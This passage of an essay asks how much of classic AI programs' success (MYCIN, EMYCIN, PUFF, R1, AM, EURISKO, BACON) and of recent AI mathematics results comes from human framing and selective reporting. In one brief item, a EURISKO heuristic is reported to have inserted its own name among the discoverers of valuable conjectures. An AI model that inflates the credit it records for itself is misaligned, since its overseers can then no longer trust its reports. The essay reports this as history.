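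Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and in a standard format. They did not know who had written each one or that one of the prescribers was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the rater thought it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
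|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, and the low scores of the student and the resident alone could explain that. With ten cases, the result suggests that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at this task, but doesn't show that it was better. The raters also disagreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

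Yu and colleagues attributed the strong performance largely to the knowledge base, which they considered more comprehensive on meningitis than the knowledge of most physicians. It drew on specialists' experience, published cases and hundreds of hospital records. One case called for a drug combination recommended only in recent journals, which someone on the project had read. The program's own advantage was thoroughness, because it never overlooked a rare disease that someone had entered, and it always checked the risk factors.

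Everyone worked from the same summaries, so the comparison was a fair test of prescribing. It did not test whether MYCIN could have examined a patient and decided what belonged in the summary.

### Taking the medical rules out

The MYCIN group believed they had kept the medical knowledge separate from the engine, so that someone could replace the medical rules with rules about another subject. In 1974 van Melle began to test this. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes the first attempt, which used the repair manual for a 1975 Pontiac. Van Melle wrote fifteen rules about the car's horn, and the engine could then run a consultation about a broken horn. The group went on to build EMYCIN ("Essential MYCIN"), which was MYCIN without its medical knowledge.

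EMYCIN is close to a natural ablation. The engine could still chain rules and ask questions, but without medical rules it could not draw conclusions about a patient. A demonstration from its manual shows how completely its competence depended on the rules people entered. The user creates an adviser on business problems and gives it a single rule, that a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees should use a large computer. When asked about a payroll problem at IBM, the program recommends a large computer. When asked about an inventory problem at Stanford, it reports that it cannot reach a conclusion, because nobody has written a rule about inventory.

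The separation was not perfect. Van Melle found places where the code used "organism" to mean "cause", and later users found medical wording in some of the prompts. More importantly, even without the medical rules, the engine still followed its designers' framing of how an adviser should reason, including the use of rules and the order of questions.

PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, shows that a system stripped of its rules can become competent again when people supply new ones. As Feigenbaum (1977) recounts in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, engineers took a version of MYCIN without its infectious-disease rules and worked with a lung specialist to extract 55 new rules from 100 carefully chosen cases. They then tested the program on 150 other cases. Its diagnoses agreed with an expert's in about 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the disease and on whether the severity had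 to match exactly or only within one degree. This agreement doesn't show how often the expert's judgement was right.

People also ran something like the opposite ablation, keeping the rules and replacing the engine with a person. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, report that a knowledge engineer would "play EMYCIN" with the specialist, asking for rules and applying them by hand in the order the program would have used. They did this to develop rules and did not score the results. Still, it suggests that a patient person could do the engine's job, though slowly, while the engine could not supply the rules that came from the specialist.

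### Counting the work

Bennett and Engelmore recorded the effort behind two other systems that people built with EMYCIN. SACON advised engineers on using a program that simulates the stresses on structures such as aircraft wings. CLOT diagnosed bleeding disorders. With Feigenbaum's figures for PUFF, and assuming a 40-hour week, the human time works out as follows:

| System | Rules | Recorded human time | Hours per rule |
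|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF | 55 | Under 50 hours with the specialist, plus under 10 person-weeks of engineering | Under about 8 |
| SACON | 170 | About 2 person-months from the expert and about the same for programming and testing | About 4 |
| CLOT | About 60 | About 60 person-hours | About 1 |

The figure for CLOT is low partly because its knowledge came from a third-year medical student and no specialist had refined it. The estimate for SACON leaves out meetings, demonstrations and "problem formulation", so the best record of human effort omits part of what a measure of problem framing should count. None of the figures includes the years of work on the systems' shared engine.

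They also leave out maintenance, and R1 shows how much that can matter. R1 (later called XCON) was a rule-based program that checked customers' orders for VAX-11 computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that it added missing parts to an order and drew diagrams showing how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together. DEC's manufacturing organization used it regularly from January 1980.

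R1 was a commercial success. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, says that DEC had already failed to write a conventional program for the task. By 1986 R1 had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and DEC estimated that it saved $25 million a year. But DEC could not keep using the version the university had delivered, which had about 750 rules. People trained in knowledge acquisition had to keep correcting and extending the rules, and the program eventually needed an expensive rewrite.

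The first section's formula for human framing per task, *f* + *F*/*N*, omits this upkeep. If people spend *U* hours a year maintaining a system that handles *M* tasks a year, upkeep adds *U*/*M* hours to each task. R1 handled roughly 11,400 orders a year. A hypothetical staff of eight, each working 2,000 hours a year on the rules, would add about 1.4 hours per order. That might be worthwhile for DEC, but it means the human contribution continued after R1 went into service.

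### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Builders of expert systems found that the slowest step was getting knowledge out of specialists and into the program. They called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Lenat (1980), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, gave two causes: specialists struggle to put what they know into words, and they use different concepts and vocabulary from the knowledge engineer. The rules of thumb that guide a specialist's judgement are the hardest knowledge to extract, and they rarely appear in textbooks or journals.

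Feigenbaum similarly observed that a specialist "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Working through many specific cases helped bring out this unrecognized knowledge. PUFF's specialist was sometimes surprised or frustrated when the program followed the rules to a wrong diagnosis, and these failures exposed what the rules had left out. The knowledge engineer therefore did more than record what the specialist said. Bennett and Engelmore found that the specialist typically produced a confused mass of unusable facts unless he and the engineer first agreed on the kind of advice to give and the main steps of reasoning.

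Randall Davis wrote the program TEIRESIAS to let specialists correct MYCIN without a programmer. When a specialist disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS led them back through the chain of rules to the point where the reasoning had gone wrong. It then helped them change a rule or add one, and ran the consultation again. It inferred from the existing rules what a new rule was likely to look like, and it could check that the new rule applied to the case. But a person still had to notice that the diagnosis was wrong, recognize the faulty step and supply the missing medical knowledge. Bennett and Engelmore wrote that only a small fraction of the necessary interactions could take place directly between a specialist and a program.

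Meta-DENDRAL went further. It grew out of DENDRAL, a Stanford program that proposed structures for unknown molecules. One of DENDRAL's main sources of evidence was the mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks up a compound and measures the fragments. DENDRAL needed rules about how molecules break, and Meta-DENDRAL looked for such rules in data, as Darden (1997) puts it in *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery*, to bypass the problem of getting them from experts. Feigenbaum describes three stages:

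1. The program interprets each data point from known molecules as a possible break and adds up the evidence for each kind.
2. It starts from the most general rule, that anything may break off from anything, and makes it more specific step by step. It abandons a branch when the evidence runs out or the rule covers too few molecules.
3. It merges overlapping rules and adjusts the rest to deal with contrary evidence.

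In some tests, Meta-DENDRAL recreated rules the group had obtained from specialists. It also found rules for a family of ringed molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out. Experts judged these rules excellent, and a major chemistry journal published a paper on them.

This was real discovery, and it is the strongest evidence in the record that a machine could take over some of the specialist's work. Meta-DENDRAL removed much of the need to interview specialists, but people still did most of the framing. They decided that rules about how molecules break were worth finding, supplied spectra from molecules whose structures they already knew, provided the language of atoms and bonds for writing the rules, and set the criteria for a good rule.

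### Brittleness

An expert system is brittle when it works well inside the area its builders prepared and fails just outside it. DENDRAL matched human experts at interpreting instrument data only for the few families of molecules that chemists had given it specialist knowledge about. MYCIN did not consider viral or fungal infections until its developers extended it to meningitis. The ten cases in the blinded test had to include at least one viral and one fungal case, and an earlier version would have had no rules for those, however well it handled bacteria.

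One extra piece of knowledge could greatly narrow an expert system's possible answers. In one analysis, DENDRAL's knowledge of mass spectrometry left more than 1.25 million plausible structures for a molecule. Its engineers then added nuclear magnetic resonance data and a simple theory for interpreting them, which left only the correct structure. By the measure of active information in the previous section, this is a gain of about 20 bits over picking at random from the original list. Some of that gain came from the new measurements, but the program had no way to determine that it needed them.

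Rules can also fail when people want to use them for something slightly different. The MYCIN group built a teaching program, GUIDON, expecting it to tutor students from any EMYCIN knowledge base. They concluded that they were wrong, because teaching requires more knowledge than giving advice. William Clancey, who developed GUIDON, explained in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that a rule linking a finding to a disease condenses a deeper account of how the disease works, and the program contained only the condensed version. RULE036, for example, treats three properties as evidence of *Bacteroides* but doesn't include the reason, which a doctor could use to tell when the rule no longer applies.

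### Whose competence was it?

MYCIN's reliance on people for its ability was consistent with Feigenbaum's view of expert systems. He argued that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from its methods of inference, so programs had to be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". On this reading, EMYCIN's inability to solve problems until people added domain knowledge confirmed the theory, and PUFF showed that engineers could apply it.

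On a critical reading, observers credited MYCIN with its builders' competence. Chollet complained that the developers of ANALOGY, a puzzle-solving program, had in effect solved the test themselves, and almost the same complaint applies to MYCIN. Given a new patient, MYCIN often used an answer that a specialist had already worked out for patients of that kind.

These readings agree about what the experiments found. The mistake was to treat a high score as evidence of medical ability that would carry over to new problems, which Feigenbaum's own theory gave no reason to expect. His theory did give reason for optimism about the effort needed to build expert systems. If ten weeks of engineering could produce a useful system for lung disease, engineers might build hundreds more for other specialties, one after another.

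Some people expected more. Lenat proposed removing the human specialist and letting programs discover knowledge themselves, and offered his program AM as evidence that they could. In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers for this kind of reasoning, and companies elsewhere invested heavily in expert systems. Buchanan was more cautious in *Expert Systems*. He saw numerous opportunities to use them on NASA's space station, but thought that many needed substantial AI research first.

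By the end of the 1980s the market for specialized AI computers had collapsed and much of the enthusiasm had gone. Expert systems still did useful work in narrow areas, but they did not grow into general experts. One reason is that the early successes were unrepresentative. PUFF, for example, interpreted numbers from an instrument in a field with settled categories. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues also note in *PUFF* that the system avoided serious problems of user acceptance because no doctor had to consult it directly. Forecasters who extrapolated from PUFF were assuming that other fields would be as easy to frame. Even where they were, every new field needed another round of interviews, so progress across fields depended on the supply of knowledge engineers.

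Language models, like expert systems, get their knowledge largely from people, and a good score from either can reflect work that someone did in advance. But nobody has to interview a lung specialist and write 55 rules before a language model can attempt a question about lungs. Since people do most of a language model's framing only once, expert systems' failures in the 1980s are weak evidence that language models will stall for the same reason.

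What people supplied to a language model is also much harder to measure. Engineers could delete MYCIN's medical rules and leave a working engine, but a language model stores its medical knowledge and its general skills in the same set of numbers. When EMYCIN had no rule about inventory, it reported that it could reach no conclusion. A language model will usually answer anyway, so its user may not notice when a question goes beyond what people prepared it to answer.

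## How much the discovery programs AM, EURISKO and BACON found for themselves

While expert systems were applying knowledge that specialists already had, some researchers wanted programs to find new knowledge. Three well-known attempts are AM and EURISKO, both by Douglas Lenat, and BACON, by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues. All three produced results that would count as discoveries if a person had reached them unaided. To judge how much the programs found for themselves, we need to know what their developers supplied and, if possible, how the programs performed without it.

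### AM's agenda

AM explored elementary mathematics without a fixed goal. In his doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) explains that he gave the program 115 simple concepts, mostly from set theory, such as union and equality. He also gave it about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for developing concepts and judging whether they were interesting. He did not give it numbers or any notion of proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalizations and so on, and most slots began empty.

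AM's basic action was to fill in one slot of one concept. It chose between the possible tasks using an agenda, a list ranked by how promising they looked:

1. A heuristic proposes a task and attaches a reason. For example, if a concept has very few examples, one heuristic proposes generalizing it, because a less restrictive version might be more interesting.
2. AM combines the ratings of all the reasons for a task into one priority number. A task similar to the last one gets a bonus for "focus of attention".
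3. AM takes the task with the highest priority and uses that priority to limit the time and memory it may spend.
4. It runs the heuristics stored with the relevant concept and with more general concepts. These can fill in slots, define new concepts or propose more tasks.
5. It returns to the agenda and takes the new top task.

Lenat (1979) prints part of an AM run in *AM article for AI Handbook*. AM had just defined the divisors of a number. Its next task was to look at numbers with very few divisors, since extreme cases are often worth examining. It found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors and 11 with exactly three. All 11 were perfect squares (49, for example, has the divisors 1, 7 and 49), so AM looked at their square roots and found that each had exactly two divisors. The user then told AM to rename "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

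AM went on to conjecture that every number has a unique factorization into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It couldn't prove either, and mathematicians already knew both. But nobody had told AM to look for primes, and its agenda, not the user, determined the order of its work. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a draft of a thesis chapter, says that all the reported discoveries came from unguided runs, and that a user who already knew what to aim for could make AM only two or three times faster.

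The same chapter counts about 200 new concepts in AM's output. About 130 were reasonable things for a mathematician to consider, including about two dozen significant ones, and the rest were useless. One useless concept was an operation that tests whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, "true" or "false", into a third. One of the few ideas new to Lenat concerned numbers with unusually many divisors. AM defined them and found a regularity in their prime factors, but Lenat developed the theory. He later learned that the mathematician Ramanujan had studied the same numbers in 1915.

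### What happened when Lenat removed parts of AM

Lenat ran several ablations, which makes AM's record better than that of most programs of its time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Every starting concept gets the same interest value | Mostly the same major discoveries, about 3 times slower |
| AM picks at random from the top 20 or so tasks | About 3 times slower |
| AM picks at random from the whole agenda, never drops a task, and starts with equal interest values | At least 100 times slower or so |
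| Lenat removes the concept of equality | AM never rediscovers equality, and never reaches the idea of a set's size |

The first two changes slowed AM down but didn't keep it from its main results, so Lenat had not needed to tune the interest values finely. Removing one starting concept, equality, kept AM from reaching arithmetic at all. Lenat knew when he removed equality that it was a key concept, so this doesn't show that all 115 starting concepts were as important. Still, the agenda could only set the order in which AM explored the ideas it could reach from its starting concepts.

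AM's route from equality to numbers also depended on Lenat, though less obviously. Few pairs of lists are equal, so AM generalized equality and got "has the same length as". A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length identical. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these collections of Ts "Numbers".

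Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM at MIT, reported in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM used CANONIZE only once, for this step, and that the heuristic could not work on the kind of concept it had just produced. He also argued that AM had only created tokens with useful properties, and that Lenat connected them to numbers by naming them. This seems too harsh a judgement of the arithmetic, because AM went on to define addition and multiplication on those tokens. But it is a fair warning about reading AM's output, since words like "Numbers" and "Primes" bring in meanings that only the human reader has.

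### The dispute over why AM worked

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as a case study of a wider problem in AI. Researchers were building impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave others little to build on. Ritchie and Hanna found AM's performance impressive but its techniques obscure. Lenat agreed with their general complaint, but maintained that the agenda worked as he had described and that the complications were in the heuristics. That is only a partial defence, because the heuristics were supposed to be the source of AM's power. If some of them contained complicated code that the thesis didn't describe, readers could not tell how much of a given discovery came from the programmer.

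In the same year, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* gave a new explanation of AM's success, in which the way AM represented concepts was crucial. AM stored each concept's definition as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. The test for a "set of sets", for instance, checks that an object is a set and that each of its elements is a set. If AM replaces "set" with "list", it gets a working test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Many ideas in elementary mathematics have very short definitions in Lisp, so small edits to one definition often produced another meaningful one.

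In *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on AM's successor, Lenat wrote that in this light "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked". AM's later performance supports him. As the program ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and edits to them rarely produced anything valuable. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the proportion of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. By then AM was also running out of useful heuristics, because Lenat had written them for sets and not for number theory. When he added some new ones, the proportion rose only slightly.

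The other evidence comes from Lenat's attempts to make a program improve its own heuristics by the same kind of editing. At first, each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, some over a page long, and the edited versions were nearly always useless. Over six years, Lenat divided the blocks into many small slots, reducing the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Useful new heuristics then began to appear. This comes close to isolating the effect of representation, although other parts of the program also changed over those years.

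So a good deal of the credit for AM's discoveries goes to the representation, and through it to the people who designed Lisp. Lenat's choice of Lisp was also one of his most important contributions, though he didn't realize it. He recorded his work on AM quite carefully. He spent about 700 hours planning, 500 coding, and 600 modifying, debugging and experimenting, and a run took about an hour of computing time. No such record could have shown how much the choice of language mattered.

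### EURISKO's winning fleet

EURISKO was meant to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. Its most famous success was in the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player designs a fleet of up to 100 spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than 100 pages of rules. A ship has about 50 parameters, such as armour, agility and fuel. Lenat thought most of the battles were tactically trivial and were decided by the fleet designs.

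Lenat prepared EURISKO by adding 146 concepts by hand, each about half a page long. They covered weapons, types of damage, the rules of the game, and the activities of playing a game and running a simulation. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had calculated that a fleet like this was optimal, and most human entrants brought something similar.

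EURISKO then changed the design, simulated a battle between the old and new fleets, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these into candidate rules, checked them against earlier battles, and used the ones that passed to guide later changes. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, and Johnson puts the total at about 10,000. By the time Lenat wrote his paper, the program had used 1,300 hours of processor time. About every 12 of those hours, usually in the morning after a night's run, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked".

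The final fleet was very different from the one Lenat had supplied. It had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost only 5, but the enemy had only about 20. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1. The fleet also included a tiny, very agile ship that normal weapons could not hit. EURISKO had come across this idea when the only survivor of a losing fleet was a lifeboat that repeated fire failed to hit.

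EURISKO won the national tournament in July 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen anyone play it. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only about a week before that tournament, which would have been too little time for the program in its first year. But EURISKO could now reuse some of what it had learned, including a rule that the best design was usually nearly, but not quite, extreme.

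Lenat said clearly that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game's rules, not principles of naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The game could be simulated completely because its rule book defined everything in it. In other fields, the simulation would limit what a program could find. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives the example of a program that experiments in a simulator built on Newton's physics. The program might rediscover or restate Newton's laws, but it could never reach relativity.

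### What 60/40 could mean

Lenat wrote that the credit for the win "should be about 60/40%" Lenat/EURISKO, and that neither could have won alone. He did not show how he got the figure. The split can't be a pair of Shapley values, because those would give each party 50% if neither could achieve anything without the other.

It can't be a share of time either. If Lenat did one review for every 12 of the 1,300 hours, he did roughly 108 reviews. If each took an hour (an invented figure), his share of the hours would be about 8%.

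EURISKO kept a record of who or what had created each concept, so one could count how many were credited to each creator. But the program generated over a hundred concepts just to track its work on the concepts Lenat had entered, and a simple count would give each of these the same weight as the idea of the unhittable ship. Heuristics could also alter the record. One that EURISKO created rose almost to the maximum rating, and Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the discoverers of valuable conjectures.

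Lenat seems to have been weighing up who had the ideas and who recognized that they were good. He says the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, while he recognized the importance of the rest and caught some errors. On that account, 40% seems low for EURISKO. The figure makes more sense if Lenat's 60% includes the 146 concepts, the starting fleet and perhaps the years he spent building the program. But he gives the figure directly after describing his reviews of the program's output, and doesn't mention the earlier work when explaining it.

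It's also unclear what would have happened without the reviews, because Lenat did not report a run of the same length without them. He says that the errors he caught would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time before being corrected by EURISKO", which implies that the program would have corrected them eventually. If so, his reviews made the win possible by the date of the tournament, and a faster computer might have replaced some of them.

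Most entrants brought about twenty large ships, which suggests that the winning design was hard for people to find without EURISKO. However, Lenat mentions that the second-place fleet was similar to EURISKO's, though less extreme, so at least one opponent had got fairly close, apparently without a discovery program.

Lenat also chose where to use EURISKO. He concluded that such programs work best in fields that people have barely explored, that a computer can simulate, and that are too large to search exhaustively. The two fields that best fitted these criteria, Traveller and the design of three-dimensional computer chips, were the two in which EURISKO found valuable new concepts and heuristics. In elementary mathematics it found no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject. Lenat acknowledged that the argument was circular, because he had derived the criteria from these results.

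### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON was a series of programs that looked for laws in tables of numbers. Langley, Simon, Bradshaw and colleagues (1987) describe it in *Scientific Discovery*. Its best-known result is Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun (*D*) to the time it takes to go round (*P*). The early version needed little more than three heuristics:

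- If a quantity has the same value in every row, propose that it is always constant.
- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, consider their product.

The table below applies these to modern figures, with the Earth's distance and period both set to 1.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
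| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance *D* and period *P* rise together, so BACON computes *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. This product rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets *D*³/*P*². The result is the same for every planet, so the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's law.

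BACON found Kepler's third law in the sense that nobody told it to use a cube and a square. But its developers gave it a table with only two columns, which held the two quantities the law relates. If they had added eight more columns, such as each planet's brightness and size, BACON would have had 45 pairs to consider before it combined anything. They also had to decide how much a "constant" could vary, because real measurements never match perfectly.

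In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) tested how hard the problem is for people once someone has prepared it like this. They gave 14 people the distances and periods without saying what the numbers were, and recorded them thinking aloud as they looked for a formula. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Their methods resembled BACON's.

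Qin and Simon took this as evidence that such discoveries require only ordinary problem solving. It also suggests that preparing the data helps a lot, since people new to the problem sometimes found a famous law of astronomy in a single session. But ten of the 14 failed, so the preparation did not make the law obvious, and BACON's search contributed something. With so few people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. The experiment also had no comparison group working from less processed data, so it can't show how much worse people would have done without the preparation.

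### Who prepared the data?

The historical objection to BACON is that Kepler did not start with the table of distances and periods that the program was given. He used the observations of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which recorded where the planets appeared in the sky, not how far they were from the Sun. To turn those positions into distances, Kepler needed a model of the solar system, and his had the Sun at its centre, which many astronomers still rejected. He also had to suspect that a planet's distance and period were related.

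The objection is strong, but it doesn't show that the final step is trivial. Kepler had approximate distances from Copernicus when he published an incorrect formula relating distance and period in 1596, and he didn't publish the correct law until 1619. He spent some of those years getting better data and some on other work, so the delay isn't a measure of how hard the formula was to find.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made the criticism more general in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*. They argued that much of the difficulty in thinking lies in turning a messy situation into a representation that brings out what matters, and that people do this before programs like BACON start. They made the same complaint about the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that finds analogies. To compare the solar system with an atom, SME used descriptions its developers had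 written, which already picked out relations such as one body attracting another and revolving around it. The critics argued that most of the work of finding the analogy was over once the descriptions were in that form.

They also argued that no separate module could prepare representations in advance, because the right representation depends on what the thinker is trying to do. They preferred programs like Copycat, which solves puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?", building its description of the letters as it searches for the answer.

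Forbus, Gentner, Markman and colleagues (1998) replied in *Analogy Just Looks Like High-Level Perception* that SME had worked with descriptions generated by other programs, and that a system can alternate between building a description and comparing it without merging the two processes. They pointed out that Copycat's developers had also supplied its concepts, for a tiny world of letters, while SME could be used in many fields.

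The reply is convincing about SME and Copycat. Both programs depended on humans for their representations, and Copycat was still limited to the vocabulary its developers gave it, even though it built its descriptions during the task. The reply is much less convincing about BACON, because an analogy program's ability to accept descriptions from another program is no evidence that any program could have prepared Kepler's data. The critics were right that BACON didn't prepare that data itself, though their argument doesn't establish that a machine could never do so.

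### Langley's five points of human influence

Langley, who had developed BACON, later accepted that people shape what discovery programs find. In *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (1998), he identified five points at which developers or users can do so:

1. **Formulating the problem:** They turn a scientific question into a task the program can attempt, such as sorting objects into classes or fitting an equation.
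2. **Choosing the representation:** They decide which variables describe the data and what form the answer can take.
3. **Preparing the data:** They collect, select and clean the data.
4. **Running the algorithm:** They set its parameters and may direct its search.
5. **Interpreting the output:** They pick out the results that matter and explain them in terms other scientists can use.

Giving BACON only distances and periods mainly involved the second and third points on Langley's list. Lenat's morning reviews of EURISKO fall under the fourth and fifth, as does naming AM's collections of Ts "Numbers", which affected only how people read the output. Lenat's choice of Traveller comes before all five, because the list starts once somebody has a question.

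Langley then reviewed seven cases in which programs had helped produce new, published scientific results. The results concerned classes of stars, causes of cancer, chemicals that cause mutations, the behaviour of metals, conjectures in graph theory, changes in ecosystems, and the steps of chemical reactions. People played a part in every case. In the work on metals, for instance, users of the program DAVICCAND could choose which variables to relate and which data to focus on. In the work on reactions, chemists gave the program MECHEM constraints that ruled out implausible pathways.

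Earlier critics had discounted the programs' discoveries because of this kind of help. Langley thought developers should welcome it and recommended that future software support it explicitly. This is sensible advice for scientists who want results, and the seven cases support it, although a list of published successes leaves out the projects where the same kind of help led nowhere. The cases provide less evidence about what the programs could have done alone, because Langley described the human role in each one but did not measure how much worse the program did without it. Software built for human intervention could make this easier to measure by logging each change a person makes and letting researchers repeat the run without that change.

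## Who chooses the problem

Choosing a question comes before all five of Langley's points of human influence. It involves judging that the question matters, that the available people and tools can answer it, and that the answer will be worth having.

A problem can be important even when the answer alone would teach little. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out, mattered to number theorists. But mathematicians widely assumed it was true, so a bare "yes" would have told them little new, and they expected much of the value to lie in the method of proof. The mathematician Terence Tao said in an interview quoted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) that people prize such problems partly because a proof should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields.

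Whether a problem is solvable depends on the solver. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, found a faster way to multiply certain small grids of numbers, among other results. The essay *AI discovers "X"* quotes an acknowledgement by AlphaEvolve's developers that outside mathematicians, including Tao, suggested the open problems behind most of these discoveries and advised on how to formulate them for the system. These mathematicians were judging what AlphaEvolve could solve as well as which problems mattered to mathematics.

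Sometimes this judgement takes no effort. In August 2026 Anthropic set its model Claude to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People contributed only the one-line statement of the goal and occasional encouragement or comments on priorities, and Claude finished in eleven days. But everyone knew beforehand that a proof existed, which isn't the case for an open problem.

### Five successes out of how many?

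Suppose a database holds 700 open problems and a system can solve only five of them. If engineers run it on all 700, it succeeds 0.7% of the time. If a mathematician first picks ten promising problems and all five solvable ones are among them, the same system succeeds 50% of the time. The entire 70-fold increase, or about 6 bits of active information, comes from the mathematician's choice of problems.

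Both percentages are correct. A reasonable forecast is 50% for the next ten problems this mathematician picks and 0.7% for a problem drawn from the database. It would be a mistake to use the 50% to forecast results on database problems.

A company can also report five successes out of ten without any skill at choosing problems. It can run the system on all 700 problems, then write up the five successes and five interesting failures. People have then added nothing to the system's performance and have only left out 690 failures. A reader who sees just the ten problems can't tell whether the company chose them skillfully or left out the other failures.

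A success rate should count every problem on which anybody ran the system, including the ones they dropped. It also helps to know how they chose the problems and how many attempts they allowed on each. The number of attempts matters because a system with a 1% chance of success on each independent run has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 runs.

The number of problems attempted matters even when the successes are impressive. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026. That would be a success rate of about 71% if its models had attempted 1,000 problems, but 0.7% if they had attempted 100,000. Either would be a remarkable achievement, but only in the first case could the models solve most of the problems people gave them.

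### The Erdős problems as a funnel

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected in an online database. They are a useful test because an AI company can run a system on the whole list instead of selecting problems itself. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes such a test, which Google DeepMind ran in December 2025 using Aletheia, an agent built on its Gemini model. The paper reports the failures as well as the successes.

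| Stage | Number | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked "open", all attempted | 700 | Erdős posed them and Bloom's database listed them |
| Answers flagged as possibly correct | 212 | Aletheia's own verifier |
| Answers with a definite grade | 200 | Mathematicians, who found the other 12 too ambiguous |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | Mathematicians |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | Mathematicians, with outside specialists |
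| Answers with no known earlier solution | 4 | The same people, after searching the literature |

People did much of the filtering. Most of the team were not specialists in the relevant areas, so they first cut the pool quickly to 27, accepting that some of their judgements would be unreliable. A smaller group of specialists then examined the 27 candidates closely.

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 validly answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Some problem statements contained errors, and nobody had given Aletheia the definitions the database used. A proof checker would have accepted such answers, because it does not test whether the problem statement matches what Erdős intended.

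Nine of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia found five of these solutions there and apparently reached the other four independently, although it might have absorbed the ideas in training. One of the four, problem 397, was a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled another.

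The count of new solutions fell from nine to four as people searched. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives the study's earlier figures of five new solutions and eight known ones, and a later version of the study reclassified one of the five as known. Two of the final four settle only one part of a multi-part question. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four would make a research paper on its own, though one of them, problem 1051, led to a paper after people and AI generalized it together.

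So the study's success rate could be reported as 31.5% (63 of 200), 6.5% (13 of 200), 1.9% (13 of 700) or 0.6% (4 of 700). The last figure best measures how often Aletheia solved a listed problem with no known solution. It may be slightly too low, because people did not grade the 488 answers that the verifier rejected.

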